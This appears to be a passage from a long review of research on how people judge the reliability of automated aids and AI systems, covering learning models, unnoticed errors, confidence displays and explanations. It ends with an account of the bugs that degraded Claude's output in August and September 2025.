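If an aid is steadily right 90% of the time and its errors fall at random, an estimate with a rate of 0.03 typically strays about 4 percentage points from the truth. An estimate with a rate of 0.35 strays about 14 points, but it responds to a real change sooner, within a few cases. A two-speed version of the delta rule therefore keeps both a slow estimate and a fast one. The operator answers with the slow estimate unless the two differ by more than a threshold, which suggests that something has changed, and then answers with the fast one.

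The two-speed version fitted best in seven of the eight conditions, on a score that penalises models for extra parameters. A version with a single learning rate fitted reasonably well, but it could not match both the jump in estimates after the latest outcome and their slower movement over dozens of ships. In the start-low condition, the two-speed version came second to a model in which the operator recalls one past outcome, usually a recent one, and bases the whole estimate on it. Without one participant who gave unusual answers, the two-speed version fitted best there too.

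These are group results, and individuals differed a great deal. For 83% of participants, one of the models fitted clearly better than the rest. Among these participants, one of the two delta rules fitted best for 26% to 61%, depending on the condition. For another 9% to 37%, the best fit was a model in which people leave their estimate alone until they decide it is wrong, then change it abruptly. The model with a beta distribution fitted best for 9% at most. A model without learning fitted best for 7% to 47%, and for more people in the small-drop condition, where there was less to notice. Some of the people it fitted may not have been trying.

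Prior expectations may explain some of the variation. In an earlier experiment, people who generally expected automation to be trustworthy adjusted more to both increases and decreases in an aid's reliability. This difference disappeared when the researchers changed what participants believed about the causes of the aid's errors.

### Two errors in a row

The two-speed model can produce sudden swings. Suppose the slow rate is 0.03, the fast rate is 0.35 and the threshold is 0.31, the average values in the high-reliability condition of the first experiment. An operator starts with both estimates at 90%.

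| Outcome | Slow estimate | Fast estimate | Difference | Operator's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 90% | 90% | 0 | 90% |
| Error | 87% | 59% | 0.29 | 87% |
| Error | 85% | 38% | 0.47 | 38% |
| Success | 85% | 60% | 0.25 | 85% |

The first error barely changes the answer because the gap between the estimates stays just below the threshold. The second error pushes the gap above the threshold, and the answer drops by 49 points. A single success then brings the answer back to 85%.

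The group averages used here are only illustrative and may not match any one student's values. Actual ratings also scattered by about 14 points around the model's predictions, so one person's ratings are unlikely to follow this exact sequence.

A drop to 38% may be reasonable, because two errors in a row are 25 times as likely from an aid that is right half the time as from one that is right 90% of the time. The operator is wise to take notice if aids often break down, but if they rarely do, two errors in a row will usually be a false alarm. An aid that stays at 90% and errs at random has about a 30% chance of making two consecutive errors somewhere in 40 cases.

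The slow estimate has the opposite weakness, because it takes many cases to catch up with a real change in reliability. Suppose the aid's true reliability falls from 90% to 50% and the operator uses the slow estimate alone. On average, each case closes 3% of the remaining gap between the estimate and the true reliability, so 0.97ⁿ of the gap is left after n cases. After about 23 cases, half the gap remains and the operator still believes the aid is right 70% of the time. Closing nine-tenths of the gap takes about 76 cases. The average slow rates in the eight conditions ranged from 0.01 to 0.04, so the halfway point comes after about 17 to 69 cases.

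How long that is depends on the job. An inspector who learns the truth about 100 castings in a shift will get through 23 of them in about two hours. A doctor who finds out whether an alert was right twice a week will need nearly three months. (A large fall would often trigger the fast estimate well before then, but a small one might not, and operators have particular trouble noticing a slow decline.)

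These rates may differ outside the laboratory. The participants were undergraduates who received course credit, had only one task and saw at most 160 ships. An inspector with years of experience may be more confident in an existing estimate and revise it only when something striking happens. A busy operator may stop keeping track. The experiments also required a new estimate after every ship, which probably made participants pay more attention to the aid's record.

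The aid's errors were also unrelated to the ships' features, so participants could learn only an overall error rate. Real operators can often learn which kinds of cases a system gets wrong. A doctor may know that a system gives poor advice for patients with certain symptoms, and an inspector may learn to doubt the casting aid's verdicts on unusual alloys.

### Errors that nobody sees

Participants in the ship experiments learned the correct answer every time. At work, operators usually find out whether an output was right only if they check it, and they may check badly.

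Suppose an operator checks a share c of a system's outputs at random, spots a share d of the errors among them, and counts everything else as correct. If the factual reliability is R, the error rate the operator sees is

(1 − R)cd

If a system is right 90% of the time, 100 of every 1,000 outputs are wrong. An operator who checks 20% of the outputs will check about 20 of the wrong ones. If the checks catch half of these errors, the operator finds about 10 errors in 1,000 outputs, and the system appears to be 99% reliable.

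The same habits make very different systems look similar:

| Factual reliability | Errors in 1,000 outputs | Errors the operator spots | Apparent reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 10 | 1 | 99.9% |
| 90% | 100 | 10 | 99% |
| 80% | 200 | 20 | 98% |
| 60% | 400 | 40 | 96% |

*The Influence of Exposure and Error Type on Estimates of Automation Reliability* (2026) evaluates users' estimates for calibration, which is how closely they match the true figure, and sensitivity, which is how much they change when that figure changes. The operator in the table does badly on both, because the estimates are too high and fall by only three points when factual reliability falls by 30.

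An operator who ignored the unchecked outputs would get a better estimate. Ten errors found in 200 checks give an apparent reliability of 95%, which is too high only because the checks missed some errors. This method works only if the operator chooses which outputs to check at random. If the operator picks suspicious outputs instead, and the 200 checked contain half of all the errors, the checks will find 25 errors and the system will look 87.5% reliable, which is slightly too low.

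People do tend to choose what they check. *Verification Learning Theory* (2026), which models how people check an AI system's verdicts, assumes that they examine its output when they doubt it, and cites earlier findings that people avoid mental effort when they can. In this theory, perceived reliability is a weighted average of the reliability that people have heard the system has and the share of verdicts they have seen to be right:

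r = (κs + m)/(κ + n)

Here s is the stated reliability, n is the number of verdicts whose correctness the person has seen, m is how many of those were right, and κ is the number of observed verdicts that the stated reliability counts for. If a person has heard that a system is 90% reliable, gives this the weight of 20 verdicts, and then sees 7 right out of 10, the estimate is 25/30, or 83%. The formula is the beta-distribution model with p = κs and q = κ(1 − s), so it has the same problem with recent outcomes.

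An operator who believes that a system is reliable checks it less and so finds fewer of its errors, which can make the system seem even more reliable. If the operator in the example checked 10% of outputs instead of 20%, the apparent reliability would rise from 99% to 99.5% without any change in the system. An operator who never checks keeps the stated figure indefinitely, because n stays at zero.

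Operators without feedback can also judge a system by whether it agrees with them. With two possible answers and independent errors, an operator who is right a share h of the time will agree with the system at the rate

Rh + (1 − R)(1 − h)

An operator who is right 80% of the time and blames the system for every disagreement would underestimate the system's accuracy. They would estimate 80% for a perfect system and 74% for one that is right 90% of the time.

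In an online experiment by Canadian researchers, an aid indicated on each of 300 trials whether a picture contained more blue or more orange squares. The picture, with a ratio of 51 to 49, then appeared for 1.2 seconds. Participants never learned the right answer, so they could judge the aid only by what they saw. The aid's reliability rose in steps from 50% to 100% for 53 participants and fell from 100% to 50% for the other 45. Trust fell in both groups. In a second experiment, the aid's reliability began at 70%, and trust rose as the aid improved.

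Judging the aid by agreement could have limited a rise in trust in the improving group, but it cannot explain a fall. The researchers suggest that the aid made a bad impression by starting at chance level and that later success could not repair it, or that participants did not notice the improvement. The first explanation is complicated by the first block of trials, in which people with the 70% aid trusted it less than others trusted the 50% aid. The experiment measured trust on a scale from "disagree" to "agree", so participants' estimates of reliability may have risen even though their trust did not.

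### Which errors count

An aid that gives warnings can fail by missing a danger or by raising a false alarm. A false alarm interrupts people, while a miss may go unnoticed unless harm follows, so d in the formula for unseen errors would be higher for false alarms than for misses. An aid that mostly missed dangers would therefore seem more reliable than one that mostly raised false alarms, even if both made the same number of errors.

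Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026), in *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*, made misses and false alarms equally noticeable. Sixty-eight people monitored drones with a collision-warning aid that was prone to one or the other. Trust fell by similar amounts in both cases, which suggests that how noticeable an error is may affect trust more than its type. But people acted on warnings more often when the aid was prone to misses, and accepted its silence more often when it was prone to false alarms.

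Such behaviour is sensible. Suppose 200 of 1,000 encounters are dangerous and two aids each make 100 errors, making both 90% reliable. The first aid makes only false alarms. It warns 300 times and is right in two-thirds of those cases, but an encounter without a warning is always safe. The second makes only misses, so all 100 of its warnings are correct, but 100 of the 900 encounters without a warning are dangerous. An operator who rated both aids equally reliable overall would still have good reason to treat their warnings differently.

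*Learning From the Slips of Others*, a study of brain activity and trust in automated agents, summarises earlier findings that errors also stand out more when people find the task easy. It describes a first-failure effect, in which the first error people see strongly influences how they treat a system afterwards. A delta rule alone does not predict this, since with a rate of 0.03 an error loses about 95% of its initial influence after 100 more cases. If first failures do have a lasting effect, people must give them extra weight or change how they use the system, for example by rejecting its advice from then on.

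Some errors are easier to notice than others, which matters for learned systems because their hardest cases may also be hard for people. Suppose an inspector at the first factory checks every verdict of the casting aid and catches 90% of its errors on common castings but only 30% on unusual ones. If the aid makes 45 errors on common castings and 40 on unusual ones in a run of 1,000, the inspector catches about 40 of the former and 12 of the latter. The aid then appears to be right about 95% of the time overall, when the true figure is 91.5%. The inspector's estimate is least accurate for unusual castings, where the aid most needs supervision. The aid appears to be right on 88% of them but is right on only 60%.

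Longer exposure reduces the effect of luck on operators' estimates. If operators each see 20 cases from an aid that is right 90% of the time, about one in eight will encounter no errors, and about one in eight will encounter at least four. After 200 cases, most will have seen the aid succeed between 86% and 94% of the time. But longer exposure does not correct for errors that operators fail to notice. The inspector in the example could work with the aid for years and become steadily more certain of a reliability estimate that is too high.

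### Believing an aid and using it

In line with Lee and Moray's 1994 finding, participants accepted the ship aid's advice more when they rated its reliability above their confidence in their own classification. An operator may therefore reject more advice after becoming better at the job, even if their estimate of the aid's reliability hasn't changed. Hutchinson and colleagues also found that acceptance and perceived reliability diverged after participants had experienced a period of low reliability, so a researcher could not infer one from the other.

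Other experiments suggest that reliability affects people's use of automation less than their trust in it. Short (2026), in *Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use*, reports a meta-analysis by Patton and Wickens in which greater reliability raised trust about twice as much as use. In Short's own two experiments, 208 and 163 participants used forecasts that were 70% or 90% reliable to decide whether to close a school because of snow. Higher reliability increased trust, use of the forecasts and the accuracy of decisions, but people still tended to follow the more reliable forecasts less than they should have.

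*Leaving money on the table* (2025), an experiment with 127 participants, similarly found that people used diagnostic aids less efficiently as the aids became more useful. Simple arithmetic explains part of the loss. Suppose a person who is right 75% of the time follows an aid on four cases in five, chosen at random, and otherwise goes with their own answer. Compared with always following the aid, this loses one percentage point of accuracy if the aid is right 80% of the time, and four if it is right 95% of the time. A person who could tell which advice was wrong would gain by rejecting it, but Short cites several studies in which people working with an aid did no better than the aid alone.

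Ku and colleagues, whom Short cites, found that trust predicted people's use of automation better when their workload was light than when it was heavy.

The US Army found a wider gap between experienced pilots' attitudes toward automation and their use of it. In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) had 17 Army aviators, who averaged almost 2,200 flight hours, handle four simulated tasks at once. The aviators could hand any task to automation, on their own initiative or when prompted. Each completed four trials of about five minutes, two with automation set at 70% reliability and two at 90%.

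The aviators used the automation at similar rates in both settings. Their use varied more with the kind of task, as they chose to hand over resource management in 59 of 68 trials and target tracking in 51, but communications in only 25 and system monitoring in 24. They were also more likely to follow a prompt when they reported a heavier workload. Neither their general willingness to trust technology nor their trust after each trial predicted how much they used the automation.

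Using the automation regardless may have been a good decision. Scores rose by about one point for every additional ten percentage points of time with the automation on, and a pilot with four tasks may prefer a mediocre aid to leaving one task unattended. With only 17 aviators, the study could also have missed a modest effect of trust or reliability. Ranes and colleagues set reliability at 70% or 90% by adjusting how quickly and precisely the automation responded, and the difference may be hard to notice in five minutes. They measured trust but did not ask the aviators how often the automation was right, so it is unclear whether the aviators missed the difference or noticed it and decided they needed the help anyway.

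## How operators judge reliability from claims, explanations and displayed confidence

Operators often cannot check a system's answers, or find out too late whether they were right. They must then judge its reliability from other evidence, such as its maker's claims, how confident it appears, how well it explains its answers, and how it did on other tasks. Experimenters have studied these cues by changing what people see without changing the quality of the system's answers.

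### Descriptions read before first use

*Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people's first impressions of a chatbot, formed from what they read about it, last once they use it. Each of 162 people worked with one of six language models from OpenAI and Anthropic after reading a web page with the model's name, release year and scores for reasoning, speed and creativity. A third read about the model they would use, a third about a stronger model, and the rest about a weaker one, so someone using GPT-3.5 might have believed it was GPT-5.

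Before using the model, people who had read the flattering description rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, against 4.79 for those who had read the unflattering one. The gap narrowed but did not close after they recreated a picture with an image generator, drafted a message for a job application and invented funny acronyms. The description did not affect the quality of their work, which depended on the model's real capability. Changes in participants' ratings were almost unrelated to the quality of their work, but were related to whether the model had met their expectations and whether they felt more capable at the tasks.

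The ratings covered usefulness, ease of use and intelligence, so they are only indirect evidence about perceived reliability. The session was also short, and the task had no correct acronym against which participants could have noticed a mistake. Clear errors might weaken a first impression faster. Morabito and colleagues also suggest that the ratings behind public leaderboards measure expectations at least as much as they measure the models. That is doubtful for leaderboards where voters compare two answers without knowing which models produced them.

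### A stated accuracy figure

Developers can also give operators a number for an AI's performance. *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of presenting that performance across five conditions, one of which had no AI. The 272 participants used details such as age, education and working hours to judge whether a person in California earned more than $80,000 a year. After 10 practice cases, they did 40 that counted towards a bonus, and they learned after each one whether they had been right. The AI was right on 80% of the cases.

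| What participants saw | Average score |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| The AI's answer | 79.0% |
| The answer, after an introduction stating that the AI is 80% accurate | 79.6% |
| The answer and the AI's confidence in it | 82.5% |
| The answer and the AI's accuracy on similar people | 81.5% |

The researchers produced the figures for similar people by training a second model on the AI's mistakes. This second model sorted people into groups, and the screen showed how often the AI had been right about the person's group, next to its overall accuracy of 80%.

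Only the last two displays raised scores significantly above those of people without an AI. Participants who knew the overall figure had about a third higher odds of following the AI than those who saw only its answers. The increase was about the same for right and wrong advice, though for wrong advice it could be due to chance. An overall average is the same for every case, so it cannot help anyone pick out the errors.

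The other two displays could help people reject wrong advice, but only when they accurately reflected the AI's limits. The researchers had chosen the cases so that half of the AI's errors came with a figure below 80% and half with a misleadingly high one. When the figure was low, the odds of following wrong advice were 39% lower in the confidence group and 45% lower in the similar-people group than among people who saw only the answer. When it was high, the odds were 2.8 times as great in the confidence group and 1.9 times as great in the similar-people group.

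In *Beyond Confidence Scores*, Gurney, Behzad and colleagues (2026) retell the experiment for physicians and recommend information about similar past cases, calling it especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident. The original results are weaker. In those cases, people who saw the AI's record on similar cases followed its errors more often than people who saw no figure. They followed them less often than people who saw its confidence, but that difference was not significant. The experiment also does not establish that showing similar-case accuracy is better than showing overall accuracy. The two groups' scores differ by 1.9 percentage points, with a standard error of about 1.7 points, so chance could easily explain the difference.

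The experiment also left little room for the overall figure to improve people's accuracy. The AI was right 80% of the time and people alone 78%, so even someone who saw the figure and always followed the AI would have gained only two percentage points. An overall figure should be more useful when a system is much better or much worse than its operator.

### Displayed confidence

A confidence display can be accurate on average and still be useless for a particular case. Suppose the casting inspection aid at the first factory showed "91.5%" beside every verdict. The figure would be perfectly calibrated, since 91.5% of the verdicts are right, but it would not help an inspector decide which castings to check. If the aid showed 95% for common castings and 60% for unusual ones, it would still be calibrated, and it would also discriminate between right and wrong verdicts. A randomly chosen right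 verdict would have a higher figure than a randomly chosen wrong one about 70% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 50% by chance.

Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, in *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (2026), tested the effect of misleading displays of confidence. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. Participants first answered alone, then saw advice from a simulated AI and could change their answer. A phrase shown with the advice stated that the system was highly, moderately or slightly confident. The advice was right on 10 of the 20 puzzles. In a pilot study, people working alone had solved about 26% of the puzzles.

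On eight puzzles, the displayed confidence was high when the advice was right and low when it was wrong. On seven this was reversed, and on the other five the confidence was moderate. After the advice, accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on the first eight puzzles and by 2 points on the seven with reversed confidence.

People who had solved a puzzle correctly were more likely to give up their answer when the AI was confidently wrong, and people who had solved it incorrectly tended to keep theirs when the AI was hesitantly right. Fregosi and colleagues measure the second tendency with an index that equals 1 when people reject correct advice as often as they accept it. The index was 0.54 when the AI's confidence matched the correctness of its advice and 6.29 when its confidence was misleading.

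Participants also rated the usefulness of each piece of advice on a four-point scale. Advice shown with high confidence averaged 2.48, and advice shown with low confidence averaged 1.87. Whether the confidence was suitable made about a fifth as much difference, with averages of 2.21 and 2.09.

The contrast between 20 points and 2 is larger than most real improvements in calibration would produce. A well-calibrated system that reports 90% confidence is still wrong one time in ten, and Fregosi and colleagues would class each of those errors as miscalibrated. Their experiment compares a nearly perfect signal with a reversed one, whereas a poorly calibrated system in practice may display confidence that is too high throughout. All participants also saw the same puzzles in the same order, so part of the difference may come from the puzzles.

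Language models tend to be consistently overconfident. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) asked models to estimate their chance of success before attempting each of 1,140 programming tasks. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most did better than chance at predicting which tasks they would solve. Developers can correct a display that is always 15 points too high by subtracting 15, but no such adjustment will help if the figures do not separate right answers from wrong ones.

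Correcting an AI's displayed confidence may also have drawbacks. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) measured how well people's confidence in their own answers matched their accuracy. Calibration error fell from 0.063 to 0.041 between the first and third phases of the experiment for people who saw the AI's original confidence scores, but did not clearly change for those who saw recalibrated scores or broad categories. This suggests that the most accurate display is not always the best for teaching people about their own limits, though it does not show that people judged the AI any better.

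### Explanations

Chatbots seldom display a probability, so most users judge an answer by the text around it. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to estimate how likely a language model's answers were to be right. Each person saw 40 questions with the model's answer and, in most cases, its explanation. The models, all now old, were GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o.

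In the first experiment, the explanations helped very little. Given one right and one wrong answer, people rated the right one higher about 59% or 60% of the time. The models' internal probabilities for their answers, which participants did not see, would have ranked the pair correctly 75% to 78% of the time. A second experiment varied the length of the explanations. Longer ones made people more confident in the answers but no better at telling right from wrong.

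The second experiment also varied the wording. Some explanations began with a statement that the model was sure of its answer, and others that it was somewhat sure or not sure. The researchers then picked out the cases where this wording matched the model's internal probability. In those cases, people estimated the model's accuracy more closely and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

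However, their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve, largely because most participants knew little about the subjects. If a model has a 40% chance of being right on a question with four options, the other three average 20% each. Someone who knows nothing about the subject should therefore still choose the model's answer, even after realising that it is probably wrong. A better estimate of reliability helps only people who have an alternative, such as looking up the answer or asking an expert.

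Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The Persuasion Paradox*, examined whether explanations help people catch an AI's mistakes. In their first experiment, 27 students tried to identify the missing panel in visual grid puzzles. They were right 37.0% of the time alone and 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer. When they then saw an explanation, their accuracy was 48.8%, while their average confidence rose from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale.

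Two further experiments compared separate groups of 20 students. One experiment used ten visual puzzles, and the other used ten verbal logic questions from a law school entrance test. The AI answered six of the ten correctly in each experiment. The researchers counted an error as corrected when a student rejected the AI's wrong answer and chose the right one.

| Task | Shown with the AI's answer | Correct AI answers followed | AI errors corrected | Overall accuracy |
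|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual | Explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Visual | Probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| Verbal | Explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Verbal | Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

On the visual puzzles, probabilities seem to have more than doubled the correction rate, from 13 of 80 wrong answers to 30 of 80. But each group had only 20 students, and all the wrong answers came from the same four puzzles. The first version of the paper reported highly significant differences in correction between conditions, but gave the same test statistic for correction as for accuracy. In the revised analysis, the differences were not significant (p = .055). With such small groups, that result leaves open whether probabilities help.

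The revision also changed the paper's conclusion. The first version described a "persuasion paradox", in which fluent explanations make people more confident and more reliant on AI without reliably making them more accurate. The revised one, titled *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, concludes that no single display was best for both tasks. On the visual puzzles, neither explanations nor probabilities significantly improved on the AI's answer alone, although probabilities had the highest scores. On the verbal questions explanations did best, raising accuracy from 48.5% with the AI's answer alone to 72.5%. (The paper again gives one test statistic for both correction and accuracy there, so the accuracy result is the firmer of the two.)

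Cohen and colleagues suggest that readers can compare a verbal argument directly with a verbal question, but have to translate a description of shapes back into a picture. The AI also often spread its probabilities over several options on the visual puzzles, which showed students that it was unsure, but frequently gave a very high probability to a wrong answer on the verbal questions. The two experiments used different tasks, models and explanations, so they cannot show which of these differences mattered.

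### An answer instead of "I don't know"

Having an answer available can change how people judge what they know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 participants. Each participant got six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a football team's uniform, and could decline to answer any of them. Some could also consult a language model.

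The researchers chose questions that the model, Step 3.5 Flash, got wrong almost every time. In one experiment, participants without the AI declined 44% of the questions, while those with it declined 3%. Across the groups that earned nothing for accuracy, 27.5% of responses were correct without the AI and 9.2% with it. People with the AI answered more questions but got fewer right, so some of them must have given the AI's wrong answer to questions they could have answered correctly themselves. Confidence, which only one experiment measured, averaged 30 out of 100 without the AI and 76 with it.

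Financial incentives helped somewhat. Participants who gained 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one asked the AI less often and got more answers right. In the experiment that measured confidence, theirs averaged 73.5 when they could use the AI. If that figure is a probability, they should have expected to gain about 5 cents per question, but they lost about 6. When the researchers reminded people of the payments before every question, those with the AI declined 8% of questions instead of 2%, still far below the 41% that people without it declined. In the last experiment the AI's answers appeared automatically, and the effect was about as large.

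Participants did not know that the researchers had chosen questions to defeat the AI, so someone who had found chatbots good at trivia could reasonably follow one here and still lose money. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that following the AI cannot be sensible delegation, because its advice was usually wrong. The experiments show how badly perceived reliability can fail when the questions change without warning, but they do not measure how much AI advice harms people in general. The researchers acknowledge that nobody has tested whether AI advice reduces "I don't know" answers as much when the AI is usually right. They also found that some stronger models could answer most of these questions, though all those they checked failed on the hardest one.

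### Success on another task

Users cannot try a general-purpose system on everything, so they have to generalise from the answers they have seen. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) use the term "human generalization function" for how people do this. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw whether it had got another question right, and then revised their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgments on questions from 79 kinds of task.

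Most randomly chosen pairs of questions produced no change in people's beliefs, which is sensible because a correct answer about a television comedy reveals little about arithmetic. When beliefs did change, the changes followed patterns that a small language model could learn to predict. The model predicted that people would revise their estimate 46% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one.

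People misjudge what a system can do when its abilities do not cluster the way human abilities do. A person who can work out how much of each extra dollar a household would spend can normally do basic arithmetic. When one model solved the spending problem, people therefore expected it to solve a basic arithmetic problem, but it got the arithmetic wrong.

A more capable model can be less reliable in use. In an example from Vafa and colleagues, one model can do only arithmetic, while another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user who understands the first model's limits gives it only arithmetic, and it is always right. If the user concludes that the second model can do all mathematics and gives it equal numbers of all three kinds of problem, it is right two-thirds of the time. Users' beliefs about a model help determine which problems they give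 it, and therefore its factual reliability in use.

Vafa and colleagues also scored eight models on how well people's predicted beliefs matched what each model could do. GPT-4 came first when right and wrong answers counted equally, but last when errors were penalized so heavily that a person would use a model only if at least 99% sure it would answer correctly. The researchers conclude that larger models can create false confidence in high-stakes uses. However, the eight high-stakes scores ranged only from 0.379 to 0.392 and were estimated from 500 sampled pairs of questions, so their order may be due to chance. The models are also several generations old.

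Beliefs about an AI can carry over even between unrelated tasks. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) found that when people ended one task with a belief in the AI 10 points higher, they began the next with a belief 3 to 4 points higher. The paper treats this as irrational because expectations should start afresh with each unrelated task. Some carry-over is reasonable, though, because a model that is better at one task is often better at others. But an error in one feature can also lead people to avoid another that works well, and success in one can make them careless with another.

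### Rejecting good advice

People can also judge a good system too harshly. The University of Milano-Bicocca's *AI gives us access to plenty of advice* (2026) describes a study of how people combine their own judgment with an adviser's. Participants gave their own judgment too much weight, even when they knew how good both were, and they fell furthest short of the best possible result when the advisers were best. One reason was that they had difficulty applying general knowledge to a particular case. People may accept that an adviser usually knows more than they do and still believe that this case is an exception. The study concerns advisers in general, but the same habit would explain why Behzad and colleagues' participants gained so little from knowing the AI's overall accuracy.

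This seems to conflict with Marcoccia and colleagues' results, in which people readily followed bad advice. A likely explanation is that people defend answers they already have, and the film questions were so obscure that many participants had no answer of their own. In Cohen and colleagues' first experiment, students gave an answer before they saw the AI's. When the two differed, students who had been least confident switched to the AI's answer 82% of the time, compared with 36% for the most confident. This is sensible if confident students were more often right, but an expert with misplaced confidence may reject advice that a novice would accept.

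Displaying low confidence can also lead people to reject correct advice, as they often did in Fregosi and colleagues' experiment. Some of this is unavoidable, because a system that accurately reports 60% confidence is still right more often than not. Operators will do better if they check such advice than if they always assume it is wrong.

### Choosing a display for the task

For systems that sort cases into categories, as in the income experiment, the evidence best supports showing operators the system's confidence in each answer and its record on similar cases. Neither has proved better. Both make an operator's estimate of the system's reliability on each case more accurate, provided that the displayed figures tend to be lower when the system is wrong. Developers can test this before release by comparing the figures for right and wrong answers.

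Explanations are more likely to help when operators can check the reasoning against the original material, as they can with a verbal argument. A programmer who can follow an explanation of a short piece of code may benefit in the same way, though Cohen and colleagues did not test this. Readers who lack the knowledge to check an explanation are likely to judge it by its length and fluency. When a chatbot answers factual questions, wording that matches the model's internal confidence gives people a more accurate impression of how reliable the answers are. Such wording should improve their decisions mainly when they can consult another source or leave the question open.

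A good display can also show operators which cases to recheck when time is limited. Suppose an inspector at the first factory can recheck 100 of every 1,000 castings. If the inspector chose them at random, they would include eight or nine of the aid's 85 errors. If the screen showed that the aid is right on only 60% of unusual castings, the inspector could instead recheck the 100 unusual ones, which contain 40 of the errors.

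Cohen and colleagues tried a similar rule on their visual puzzles. The rule accepted the AI's answer when the AI's first choice was clearly more probable than its second, and otherwise used the student's. It was right 69.5% of the time, compared with 60% for the AI alone. They applied the rule to answers that students had already given, so they treat the result only as a benchmark.

Such rules depend on what the developers have measured. The aid can display its accuracy on similar castings only if there are enough past results for each kind, and there would be none for an alloy on which it has never been used.

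## How beliefs about reliability and actual reliability drift apart

An estimate of reliability can be accurate when someone forms it and wrong a month later. Sometimes the system changes but people's estimates don't. In August 2025, for example, bugs began to degrade some answers from Anthropic's language model Claude, and the company's tests did not detect the decline. In other cases the system stays the same but is used in different situations, as when the casting aid is used at a site with more unusual castings. People's confidence can also change when neither the system nor its work has. Over several years of safe flights, NASA grew used to damaged seals in the space shuttle's booster rockets, until a seal failed in 1986 and the shuttle Challenger broke apart.

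### Noticing a silent decline

Silent degradation is a fall in a system's reliability that happens without the system alerting its users. In *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids*, Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026) at Tsinghua University in Beijing estimated how large such a fall has to be before people report it. They reanalysed an experiment in which 60 people used an automated aid to inspect smartphone screens for scratches.

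Each person went through 12 scenarios. In the training phase, usually 60 cases long, the aid was right either 75% or 90% of the time. Over the next 100 cases, its reliability either stayed the same or was 5 or 10 percentage points lower. Participants checked the aid's verdicts and pressed a "Failure" button when they first judged that its reliability had permanently fallen.

| Reliability in training | Loss reported half the time within 40 cases | Loss reported half the time within 100 cases | Reports within 100 cases when nothing had changed |
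|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 10.14 points | 2.52 points | 31% |
| 90% | 9.65 points | 4.59 points | 9% |

The last column comes from the curve that Tan and colleagues fitted to the reports. After 100 cases, people seem to have noticed smaller losses in the worse aid, but they also reported far more losses that had not happened. Their lower threshold therefore reflects a greater readiness to press the button, not necessarily sharper perception. Tan and colleagues suggest that a good early record leads people to dismiss the first extra errors as chance.

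An ideal counter would not have done much better than the typical participant. Suppose the counter sees every error, knows the aid's original error rate exactly, and decides after 100 cases whether to raise the alarm:

| Change in reliability | Typical participant | Ideal counter |
|---|---|---|
| 90% to 85% | Detects 55%, with 9% false alarms | Alarm at 15 errors: detects 54%, with 7% false alarms |
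| 75% to 70% | Detects 68%, with 31% false alarms | Alarm at 28 errors: detects 70%, with 28% false alarms |

Much of the difficulty therefore comes from chance variation in the number of errors. An aid that is right 90% of the time makes 10 errors in 100 cases on average, but 14 are not unusual, and an aid whose accuracy has fallen to 85% often makes only 12. An operator who learns faster from recent outcomes, as in the delta rule, will notice a real fall sooner but will also see more falls that have not happened.

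The comparison assumes that the aid's errors are independent. It also gives the counter an advantage, because participants had to learn the original error rate from a training phase with only about six errors in the 90% condition. However, the fitted figures describe a typical participant, and people differed widely in how readily they reported a failure. The model implies that, on average across all participants, the false alarm rate was roughly 17% and the detection rate for the fall from 90% to 85% was roughly 54%. A counter with the same false alarm rate would catch about 70% of such falls, so the group as a whole used the evidence less well than its typical member.

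Participants also knew to watch for a decline. Operators who expect the system to stay the same and check only some of its outputs will probably do worse.

### Claude's faults in August and September 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* explains how users noticed a decline in the quality of Claude's responses that the company's evaluations had missed. Three faults in the software that runs the models caused the decline.

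On 5 August, the company began sending about 0.8% of requests for its Claude Sonnet 4 model to servers configured for very long inputs. On 29 August, a routine change to how it spread requests across servers made the problem much worse. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misdirected. Follow-up messages in a conversation usually went to the same server as the first, so some users got one poor answer after another.

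On 25 August, a faulty setting on some servers occasionally gave high probability to words that should have been very unlikely. An answer in English might contain a Thai word, or a program might contain an obvious syntax error.

The third fault appeared at about the same time, when Anthropic rewrote the code that chooses each next word. Its engineers removed a workaround they had added in December 2024 for a related problem, because they believed they had fixed the cause. The workaround had been hiding a deeper fault in a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a chip. With the workaround gone, the system sometimes excluded the most probable word. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and the fault could change when engineers switched on their debugging tools.

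Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic could not distinguish these complaints from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation only in late August, when the complaints had become more frequent and persistent. It removed the second fault on 2 September and began correcting the other two on 4 September. On 12 September it announced in *Model output quality* (2025), on its public status page, that it had found the causes, and it closed the incident five days later.

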